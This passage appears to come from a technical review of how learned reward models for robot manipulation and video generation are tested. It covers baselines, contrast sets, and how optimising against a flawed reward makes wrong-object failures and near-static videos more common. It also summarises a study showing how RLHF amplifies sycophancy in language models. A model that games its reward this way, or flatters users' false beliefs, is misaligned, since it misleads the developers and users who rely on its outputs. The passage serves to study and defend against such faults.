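In the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, the robot handles an object competently but breaks the instruction, for example by choosing the wrong object or destination. In one case, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score for this attempt rose to full completion. Of the nine evaluators plotted, only VLAC-Cut, a specialised reward model, ended with a score near zero.

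The Persistence/Reversal suite tests whether a score drops when the robot undoes its own work. In one case, a robot told to put books back on a shelf knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Scores from five of the nine evaluators fell to 0.05 or below, but those from VLAC-Cut and another specialised model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than before the shelf was knocked over.

The Visibility suite keeps the attempt the same and changes the camera. In one successful attempt, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera shows every step, while the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. The low score is wrong because the attempt succeeded, even though it may look cautious. The correct response to the wrist view is to report that it doesn't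 show enough to judge.

### Value-order correlation and the clock

A common test of progress rewards can't detect most of these errors. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced value-order correlation (VOC) as a cheap way to compare progress estimates across many robot datasets. For a video with scores v₁ to v_T,

VOC = rank correlation of (v₁, …, v_T) with (1, …, T)

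VOC runs from −1 to 1. In an expert demonstration, progress increases with time, so an accurate progress score should have a VOC near 1.

The same reasoning fails when an attempt goes wrong. Suppose the cup's true progress at five moments is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0, because the gripper drops it at the end. A reward that reports these values exactly has a VOC of 0.21, while a clock, which tracks only elapsed time, has a VOC of 1. Testers therefore usually calculate VOC on successful recordings, but the clock also puts the moments in the right order on those.

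Liang and colleagues included a clock as a shortcut control, which ignores the images and outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed. It scored 1.000 on Pearson's correlation, which they used instead of a rank correlation and averaged over successful attempts. No evaluator scored as high. They also measured how well final scores rank attempts at the same task by completion, using Kendall's τ_a, which is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, with no adjustment for ties. The clock ends every attempt at 1, so all pairs tie and its τ_a is zero. Its output also never falls, so it detects none of the moments when the task state gets worse.

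Ma and colleagues found that when they gave a vision-language model the frames in order, it tended to return steadily rising values however good the attempt was. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles all the frames except the first. This makes a high VOC better evidence, because the model can't get the order from the frames' positions in the input, but the recordings are still ones in which nothing goes wrong.

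An ablation in *ROBOMETER* (2026) shows how little VOC can reveal about failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained their reward model in three ways and tested each version on robots and scenes outside the training data.

| Training | VOC | τ_a for ranking failed, suboptimal and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons between attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
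| With failed attempts as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to rank attempts doubled, while VOC barely changed. A developer choosing among these versions by VOC would have had no reason to prefer the one trained on failures.

### The always-rising predictor

A direction test checks whether the score rises when the task state improves and falls when it gets worse. Liang and colleagues ran this test on 17,381 one-second steps in which the task state changed, and counted an unchanged score as an error. For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. Falling F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of falling F1 and the F1 for rises.

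About 90.2% of the steps were rises, so a predictor that always answers "rising" has higher accuracy than every evaluator in the study. Its F1 is 0.948 for rises and zero for falls. Its Macro-F1 is therefore 0.474, higher than that of half of the 18 specialised evaluators that used a single camera.

Falling F1 should also be compared with a trivial baseline. A predictor that always answers "falling" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, so its falling F1 is 0.178. Five of the 18 specialised evaluators scored lower than this, and the best of the 18, VLAC-Cut, reached only 0.272.

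Recall on one kind of fall can also mislead, because an evaluator whose score falls at random on a quarter of all steps will catch about a quarter of the wrong placements by chance. Liang and colleagues therefore compare recall on each kind of fall with how often the evaluator predicts a fall overall.

### Good results on one test and bad results on another

False credit measures more directly whether a reward gives high scores to failed attempts. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed attempts from the first two suites had a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. By definition, about half of the completed attempts reach that median, so a false-credit rate near 50% means that these failures score about as well as completed attempts. The clock's rate would be 100%, because it gives every attempt the same final score.

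The table lists this measure alongside the others. The last column shows the percentage of attempts that were fully completed among the 10% with the highest final scores. In a random selection, 47% would be fully completed.

| Evaluator | VOC | Falling F1 | False credit | Completed among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 6% | 87% |
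| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 | 9% | 100% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | not reported | 93% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 50% | not reported |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.169 | 72% | 40% |

With only 34 attempts, the order of the top three on false credit is uncertain. A rate of 3% corresponds to one attempt, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.5% to 15%. The interval for VLAC-8B runs from about 55% to 84%, so the gap between the best and worst evaluators is too large to attribute to chance.

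One number can't summarise how well a reward works. RoboReward-4B grades attempts from 1 to 5, and its output stayed the same on 73% of the steps, so it missed nearly all the falls. It was still good at finding completed attempts. VLAC-Cut, by contrast, had the best falling F1 of the specialised models but gave false credit to half of the failures. It also detected only 15% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved.

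Final scores were generally more reliable than moment-by-moment scores. In 28 tasks, some recorded attempts were more complete than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in 85% of these tasks, and Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14 each did so in 75%. TOPReward, which uses the probability a vision-language model assigns to the answer that the task is complete, did so in 38%, below the 44% expected from a random choice.

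For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores also correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state on most of the 131 attempts that had a setback or ended incomplete. But the differences were small, with a median of at most 0.05 between the two correlations for every evaluator.

### What current general-purpose models add

The newest general-purpose models make it harder to blame these failures on weak vision or outdated training. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all detected falls better than the best single-camera specialised model, despite not being trained specifically as robot rewards. However, they mostly detected visually obvious failures. After a drop or a bad release, their recall was 10 to 36 percentage points higher than their overall rate of predicting falls, but after a placement in the wrong destination it was at most four points higher. Detecting a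 wrong placement requires comparing the destination with the instruction, because the movement itself looks like progress.

The question format also changes the result. Liang and colleagues first showed a model two observations a second apart and asked whether the second was closer to the goal. In another format, they showed the whole sequence and asked for a completion percentage at each moment. With the first format, GPT-6.1 Sol found 36% of falls, and 33% of the falls it predicted were real. With the second, it found 24%, but 74% of its predictions were real. Checking one format therefore doesn't validate the other, even for the same model.

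On 205 clips recorded by three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falling cases in the two-observation format rose from 0.348 with the main camera alone to 0.514 with all three. Some of its apparent errors of judgment therefore came from a poor view.

Liang and colleagues tested models on 22 videos with no visible evidence about the task. When asked to compare pairs of observations, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. But the prompt required them to choose between better and worse, even when the evidence was ambiguous. The result shows that models give unsupported answers in this format, not that they would fail to abstain if allowed to. A tester who uses such a model should add an option to abstain and measure how often the model uses it.

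Training also needs a rule for rollouts on which the reward abstains. Giving them a score of zero would penalise them as if they had failed. The training code could instead leave them out of the group when calculating advantages. But then a failed rollout would escape a penalty if the decisive moment was hidden from the camera, and the policy might learn to put the arm between the camera and the plate. Developers should therefore track how often the reward abstains during training.

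### Building a small contrast set

A tester can build a useful set for one reward with fewer than a thousand videos. The tester first lists the cues that the reward might depend on. For Wang and colleagues' formula, for example, stillness and smooth motion are obvious candidates. For each cue, the tester then collects rollouts that have the cue without the target and pairs them with ordinary rollouts from the same starting image. The table gives examples for a reward meant to measure whether the cup ends up on the plate.

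| Contrast case | How to obtain it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Repeat the first frame for the length of the video | Lower than a success |
| Smooth but wrong | Record a steady carry that ends beside the plate, or one that moves the wrong cup | Lower than a success |
| Attractive but failed | Choose clean videos from the reference set whose commands failed when executed | Lower than a success |
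| Achieved and lost | Let the arm place the cup and then knock it off | A drop when the cup falls |
| Decisive view missing | Score a success from a camera that can't see the plate | Abstention or lower confidence |
| Unattractive but successful | Choose successes with background flicker, a slow approach or a second try | Higher than a failure |

The last row is meant to detect a reward that gives low scores to anything unusual, because such a reward would pass most of the other tests.

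Attractive failures are the most valuable test cases because they are closest to what a good generator produces. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a robot pours nuts from a cup onto a plate. The pouring looks like steady progress, and the GVL and ReWiND rewards keep rising even though some of the nuts land outside the plate.

Errors that a robot could recover from are worth testing as a separate group. *RoboValue* (2026), another benchmark for robot rewards, starts from an execution error and compares three continuations, in which the robot ignores the error, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. A reward that rises during both repair attempts is responding to the activity rather than its result. *RoboValue* also includes tasks completed in different valid orders, where the reward should give the same step the same credit in each order.

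The easiest way to test whether the reward depends on the instruction requires no new video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues took successful recordings of several tasks and scored every video with every instruction. The matching pairs should receive most of the reward. With five tasks, a scorer unaffected by the instruction would give them about 20% on average. This test is easier to pass than the wrong-cup case, though, because videos of different tasks usually differ in many ways.

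The increasingly choppy video copies that Li and colleagues used are a good way to test rewards meant to measure visual quality. One copy shows every second frame twice, another shows every fourth frame four times, and the last is completely frozen. Whether these copies should score lower depends on what the reward is meant to measure, because a choppy video of a success looks worse but still shows the cup on the plate.

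The test also needs videos with false motion, because a reward designed to penalise still videos may simply score any movement highly. Li and colleagues made such videos by shifting and rotating each frame slightly at random, which produces a lot of change but no meaningful action. They trained their reward to penalise both reduced and false motion. When they left false motion out of the training, the reward still scored the original above the mildly slowed copy every time, but scored it above the jittery copy in only 53% of cases, about the same as guessing.

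Every contrast test needs a chance baseline. Li and colleagues count how often one of the three copies with less motion scores highest, rather than the original. A random scorer would favour a copy 75% of the time, because three of the four candidates are copies. VideoScore, a learned video reward, favoured a copy in 80% of 120 cases, which is compatible with guessing. The 97% for the combined reward described earlier reflects a real preference for less motion. Human raters chose the original over the mildly slowed copy in 96% of votes.

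Twenty pairs of each kind are enough to find large faults. If the reward orders all 20 correctly, the Wilson interval still includes error rates of up to 16%. The pairs should come from different starting images, and the tester should also score them with simple controls, such as elapsed time, the total change between frames, and image sharpness. If a control orders the pairs as well as the reward does, the set doesn't yet rule out that the reward relies on that shortcut.

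For each pair, the record should contain:

- the task, the starting image, and whether the case is natural, staged or edited
- the cue that the two rollouts share and the moment or object that distinguishes them
- the expected order, decided before anyone sees the scores
- both scores over time, with the camera, frame rate, prompt and reward version
- the advantage that the contrast case would receive in a group of ordinary rollouts

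The last entry shows how the error would affect training. Suppose a static video with a score of 0.95 replaces the worst of the eight cup videos in the first example. Its advantage would be 1.41, the highest in the group, so training would make static videos more likely.

Once a developer uses a contrast case to repair the reward, that case is no longer an independent test. Li and colleagues therefore also tested their reward on kinds of freezing that their training data didn't contain. It scored the original higher than the frozen version in 91% to 100% of those cases.

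### Whether rare and constructed cases matter

A contrast set can exaggerate how often a reward gives false credit. The initial policy may never produce a frozen video, and if only 1% of rollouts put the cup in the wrong place, a reward that accepts half of them makes this error on just 0.5% of all rollouts. RRM-Bench-1K uses real attempts but deliberately concentrates the difficult ones, so a false-credit rate of 50% there isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

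Training changes how common a failure is. If a failure occurs in 2% of rollouts and its odds double six times, it will occur in more than half. Liang and colleagues argue that training a policy on a reward pushes it towards cases where motion, time or appearance diverges from the task. They cite CriticHack, in which optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both task success and wrong-object failures.

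Li and colleagues' experiments support both the objection and the reply. Choosing the best of several natural outputs caused no comparable loss of motion. Fine-tuning one video editor, UniVideo, on the combined reward cut motion by 61%, even though the videos matched the text better on a separate measure. Fine-tuning a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, on the same reward increased motion by 19%, but that experiment used only eight source videos. A fault found with constructed cases is therefore a reason to check for it during training, but doesn't prove that it will occur there.

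These failures also occur outside constructed tests. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes generators that collapse into static video because a single overall reward doesn't penalise it effectively, and adds a separate motion score. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) reports that existing rewards tend to favour sharp, stable videos and so suppress motion. On a real robot, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward still raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 55%, but the policy reached 85% with their own reward.

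Mild versions of a failure can matter more than extreme ones, because training usually changes a generator gradually. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave low scores to frozen clips but scored mildly slowed clips about as high as the originals. A reward that scored clips this way would pass a test that used only frozen videos, but it would do little to stop a generator from producing videos with somewhat less motion.

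## When a reward passes the checks and training still increases a failure

Developers often trust a reward if it scores successes above failures on the initial policy's rollouts and task success then rises during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues found in *CRITICHACK* (2026) that a reward can pass both checks while training makes a robot act on the wrong object more often. They also worked out why this happens and how to predict it from the initial policy's rollouts.

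### The wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm faces a cabinet with the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer is already partly open, so it is an easy one to pull by mistake. Luo and colleagues sort the rollouts into three types, using simulator data that the reward models never see:

- In a success, the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- In a wrong-object failure, the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.
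- Every remaining rollout is an "other failure". Most of these make little progress.

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The initial policy was trained on demonstrations alone. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each training run used 5,040 rollouts.

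They compared four rewards. The first is the success probability that Robometer gives after seeing eight frames and the instruction. The second is the grade from RoboReward-8B, rescaled to 0–1. The third follows the recipe that Robometer's developers published, which applies a penalty at every step, adds the model's progress estimate, and stops counting once the success probability passes 0.6. The fourth is a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer is open in the simulator.

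The table gives the changes in percentage points on 512 evaluation seeds, which fix the random choices in each rollout. Before training, the policy succeeded on 17.2% of these seeds and had wrong-object failures on 14.1%.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled open, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
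| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. These runs differed from the ground-truth runs only in their reward, and they ended with wrong-object failures 9.2 points higher (95% interval ±3.8). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27%. But over all eight Robometer runs, in about half of the additional successes, the robot also pulled the upper drawer open. The rate of success without opening that drawer rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the ground-truth reward.

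Results from a second initial policy, with a different drawer layout, show where the new failures came from. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts from before and after Robometer training, matched by seed. In 302 pairs an "other failure" became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned attempts that opened no drawer into attempts that opened a drawer, though often the wrong one.

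The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the first initial policy and three trained policies per reward on a real arm, with no further training. Wrong-object failures occurred in 10 of 120 trials before training, 29 of 120 after Robometer training and 12 of 120 after ground-truth training. The failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the ground truth, with an interval from about 4 to 25. Successes rose from 13 to 21 with Robometer and to 24 with the ground truth, but the Robometer increase could be due to chance.

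### How the overall AUC hides the failure

The initial policy's 512 rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Robometer's AUC for separating successes from all failures was 0.850, which most testers would call good, but its AUC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both figures can be true because the overall AUC is a weighted average:

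AUC(success, all failures) = w × AUC(success, wrong object) + (1 − w) × AUC(success, other failures)

Here w is the wrong-object share of the failures, 72/424 or 0.17. The formula is exact, since the AUC averages over pairs of a success and a failure, and each failure belongs to one type. With the measured values,

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

The overall AUC is high because Robometer easily distinguishes attempts that make no progress from successes. If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUC would still have been 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.76. The rarer a failure is, the less it affects the overall AUC. If wrong-object failures had made up only 5% of the failures, the same reward would have had an overall AUC of 0.90.

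The masking was worse with the second initial policy. Across 20,992 rollouts from that policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUC was 0.813, but the AUC against wrong-object failures was 0.372. Robometer therefore tended to score the wrong drawer above the right one. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

To test whether Robometer uses the instruction, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored rollouts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02 for every type of rollout. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had pulled the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores therefore depend on whether the task is to open a drawer, but they don't reliably distinguish between drawers.

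The cause may lie in the training data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues taught Robometer to follow instructions by pairing a video with an instruction from another task, and the two usually differ in much more than the choice of object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues note more generally in their survey that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failed ending its negative examples cover, unless it links the instruction to the objects in some other way.

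Robometer's developers, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, had reported the opposite result. In their real-robot experiment, a policy trained with Robometer to put a bowl on a table learned to avoid moving the wrong object. An extended version of their paper also shows the progress score staying low while robots do something plausible that the instruction didn't ask for. These results are compatible with the drawer experiment, since a model may distinguish a bowl from other objects more easily than one drawer from the next. But a good result on one task doesn't establish that the reward identifies the right object on another.

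### Which outcomes training makes more common

The KL penalty described earlier makes it possible to calculate what ideal training would do. Let π₀(x) be the probability of rollout x under the initial policy, r(x) its score and β the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities π(x) that maximise

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / π₀(x)]

The solution takes four steps.

1. Raising π(x) slightly changes the objective at the rate r(x) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − β.
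2. At the maximum, this rate is the same for every rollout. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a rollout with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective.
3. So log[π(x)/π₀(x)] equals r(x)/β plus a constant, which gives π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Adding up all rollouts with outcome c gives p(c) = p₀(c) × M_c / M, where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with that outcome and M is the average over all initial rollouts.

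A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. In that case exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the result simplifies to

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean score of c − mean score of all rollouts) / β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. It doesn't need to outscore success.

This example is invented, but its proportions are close to those of the drawer task. Suppose every rollout of a given type gets the same score. With β = 0.5, the weights exp(r/β) are 4.95 for successes, 4.48 for wrong-object failures and 1.49 for other failures. Multiplying each weight by that type's initial share, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives the first column of results. The next two columns show the same calculation for stronger optimisation.

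| Outcome | Score | Initial share | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 17% | 34% | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.75 | 14% | 25% | 33% | 6% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 69% | 41% | 1% | 0% |

The mean score at the start is 0.38, far below 0.75, so wrong-object failures and successes both become more common as the other failures become rarer. Wrong-object failures decline only once the other failures have nearly disappeared and the small gap between 0.80 and 0.75 starts to matter.

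Real scores vary within each type, and under strong optimisation only the highest ones matter. If wrong-object failures have the highest scores, they replace successes instead of declining. Luo and colleagues saw this in a smaller drawer experiment, where they kept the diffusion model fixed and trained only the choice of which of 24 noise sequences to start from. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer who tracked success would have noticed this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

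The condition on mean scores comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who asked in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. When they used best-of-n, agreement became more common on those prompts as n grew and less common on the others, as the condition predicts.

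Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for best-of-n. If U is the share of the initial policy's rollouts that score no higher than a given rollout, the frequency of a failure changes by n times the covariance between the failure and Uⁿ⁻¹. As n increases, Uⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero for all but the top-scoring rollouts. If rollouts with the failure have a modest average score but a few score extremely high, the failure can therefore become rarer with best-of-4 and more common with best-of-64.

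### Finding the rollouts that a failure competes with

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the overall mean is the right comparison. Luo and colleagues' second task shows that the overall mean isn't always the right comparison. A robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy learned from demonstrations in which half of the stacks used the decoy, and it mostly picks a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the red and near-red cubes, it usually kept stacking the cube from the same position.

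A policy of this kind replaces stacks of the target with stacks of the decoy, so wrong-object stacks should become more common if they score higher than correct stacks, whatever the failed attempts score. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, even when the near-red decoy was there. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only when the decoy was in that position.

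They recorded predictions for three arrangements before training. With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. With the two cubes swapped, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero, and success reached 88%. In the third, the target was in the first position and the decoy alternated between near-red and blue during training. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero, because the low scores for stacking the blue cube made the first position the better choice on average.

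A tester who compared wrong-object stacks with all rollouts would have predicted that training increases wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements, and been wrong in two. To predict the third arrangement correctly, the tester also had to know that the policy makes a single choice of position that applies to both decoys. A tester who treated the decoys separately would have predicted that correct stacks become less common relative to wrong ones when the decoy is near-red. The check therefore depends on judging what the policy can vary, and swapping objects in the initial rollouts is a practical way to inform that judgment.

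### A check by type of failure

After collecting and scoring the initial policy's rollouts and labelling each failure by type, the tester takes two more steps:

1. For each type of failure, decide which rollouts it can replace.
2. Flag the reward if the mean score of that type exceeds the mean score of the rollouts it can replace.

Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts for this check, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run. In the real-robot trials of the initial policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would also have flagged the reward on real video.

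The table lists all nine settings in which they applied the check and then fine-tuned the full policy. An asterisk marks the two predictions they made after training; they made the other seven before it. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.

| Task and starting point | Reward | Mean score of wrong-object rollouts | Mean score of competing rollouts | Predicted to increase? | Wrong-object rate before and after |
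|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first initial policy | Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, first initial policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, first initial policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy | Robometer* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17%, 20% |
| Drawer, first initial policy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14%, 16% |
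| Stacking, near-red decoy second | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, both decoys second | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20%, 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when judged by whether the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward. In the only unflagged case where the failure rate rose, from 14% to 16%, the ground-truth reward produced the same rise.

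The nine-out-of-nine score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the settings cover only two tasks, and four of them reuse the same drawer rollouts. The most convincing evidence is from the two near-red stacking arrangements, where swapping the cubes reversed both the prediction and the result.

The check predicts the direction of a change but not its size. On the drawer task, the gap between the two means was 0.29 for Robometer, 0.16 for RoboReward-8B and 0.07 for the recipe, yet wrong-object failures rose by about 11 points with each. One reason is that this training, like EVA's, rescales its advantages, which removes the effect of the reward's scale.

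### Repairing the reward

If the check flags a reward, a shorter or gentler training run reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures rose by an average of 0.7 points after ten rounds of training, 2.0 after twenty and 3.8 after forty.

Luo and colleagues' repair, the re-rendered reward, removes the credit a rollout earns by moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated rollout, they restore the simulator state behind each of Robometer's eight frames, put the unnamed objects back in their starting positions, and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot pulled the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer where it began, and the robot appears to have achieved nothing. The method requires no labels and no change to Robometer.

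On the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer did the most harm, all three runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 after ordinary Robometer training. Re-rendering the frames without moving any objects back didn't help, so the benefit comes from moving the objects back.

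The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction, and it targets only one kind of mistake. In the cup task, it would remove the credit for moving the wrong cup, but not for carrying the right cup to a saucer, because the instruction names that cup and it stays where the robot left it. A task that requires moving an unnamed object, such as a lid covering the plate, would need an exception.

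Some simpler repairs failed. Luo and colleagues tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But another drawer had been nudged in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512. They also subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. The difference was higher for wrong-object failures than for successes in about 80% of pairs, because naming the top drawer had raised the scores of the successes.

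With the second drawer policy, a small success classifier fitted to 384 labelled rollouts worked better. It gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12, and training on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing those failures. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's output gave nearly the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable once the classifier was available.

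Showing the reward model examples of the failure may also help, even without retraining it. When Tian and colleagues added failure videos to GVL's prompt, GVL gave similar behaviour almost no reward from the moment of the failure, but they didn't train a policy with the corrected scores.

If a detector can recognise the failure during training, a penalty can be the simplest repair. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops the failure from becoming more common. It is β × log(M_failure / M_rest), where M_failure and M_rest are the averages of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with and without the failure. In the invented example with β = 0.5, these averages are 4.48 and 2.18, so the penalty is 0.36. Subtracting it lowers the wrong-object score from 0.75 to 0.39 and keeps the share of wrong-object rollouts at 14%. But training may then produce wrong-object rollouts that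 the detector misses.

### Where the predictions can fail

The check covers only the failure types that the tester has named. If Luo and colleagues had treated all failures as one type, the mean score of failures would have been about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32. The check would have correctly predicted that failures as a whole would become rarer, but missed the type that became more common. When any rollout can replace any other, a type can meet the condition only if some of its rollouts score above the overall mean. A tester looking for unnamed types can therefore start by watching the failures above that mean, in order of score.

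Rare failures are harder to catch, even when the sample contains some. A few examples give only a rough estimate of their mean reward, and with strong optimisation a single very high score can matter more than the mean.

The calculation also assumes that training only changes how often existing behaviour occurs. A rollout that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score, but real training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters by reweighting the 512 initial rollouts with the exponential formula. They chose β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training, then compared the predicted and measured changes, in percentage points.

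| Drawer policy and reward | Success: predicted | Success: measured | Wrong-object: predicted | Wrong-object: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First policy, ground truth | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second policy, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second policy, success classifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly wherever the measured change is clearly different from zero, but the predicted size can be off by a factor of two. In the last row, the classifier's scores rose as much as the formula assumed, but success rose by less than half the predicted amount, so much of the gain in score didn't come from additional successes.

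The trained policies also moved much further from the initial policy than the change in outcomes required. On the drawer task, a KL distance of about 0.1 would be enough to produce the new mix of successes and failures, but the Robometer policies ended about 2.5 away per decision, or about 185 over the 75 decisions in a rollout, counting every denoising step. Most of that movement did not affect the mix of outcomes, but it could have included behaviour that appears nowhere in the initial rollouts. A check on the initial policy alone can miss failures like EVA's near-static videos, which were rare until training made them common.

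## How far agreement before training predicts the result of training

The AUC, Pearson's r and the other measures of agreement are averages over the sampled rollouts. Optimisation changes which rollouts occur, so an average taken before training may apply to few of the rollouts the trained policy produces.

### A reward with a correlation of 0.92

Suppose 99% of the initial policy's rollouts get a score equal to their quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% exploit a fault in the reward and score 1.2, although their quality is 0. The correlation between score and quality is 0.92, and the reward ranks 98% of random pairs correctly.

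Best-of-n picks an ordinary rollout only if none of the n rollouts is an exploit, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. The best of n ordinary rollouts has an average quality of n/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the choice:

| Rollouts drawn | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
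| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

With 100 draws, the result is worse than choosing at random. Among the rollouts that best-of-100 selects, the correlation between score and quality is close to −1, because the exploits have the highest scores and the lowest quality.

Another reward with the same correlation could be harmless. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.92, best-of-n achieves 92% of the gain it would with a perfect reward, whatever n is. The correlation doesn't show whether the errors are small and spread over all rollouts or large and concentrated among the highest-scoring ones.

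A random sample of 100 rollouts also has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1 and doesn't show the problem.

### What the correlation does predict

The exponential reweighting rule from the previous section shows how much a correlation can predict. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. Differentiating the expected quality with respect to t gives

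d E_t[quality] / dt = Cov_t(score, quality)

The subscript means that both the average and the covariance are for the policy at that level of pressure. At t = 0 this is the initial policy, whose covariance the tester has estimated. If that covariance is positive, a small enough amount of ideal optimisation will raise quality. With more optimisation, the result depends on covariances among rollouts that may have been rare at the start.

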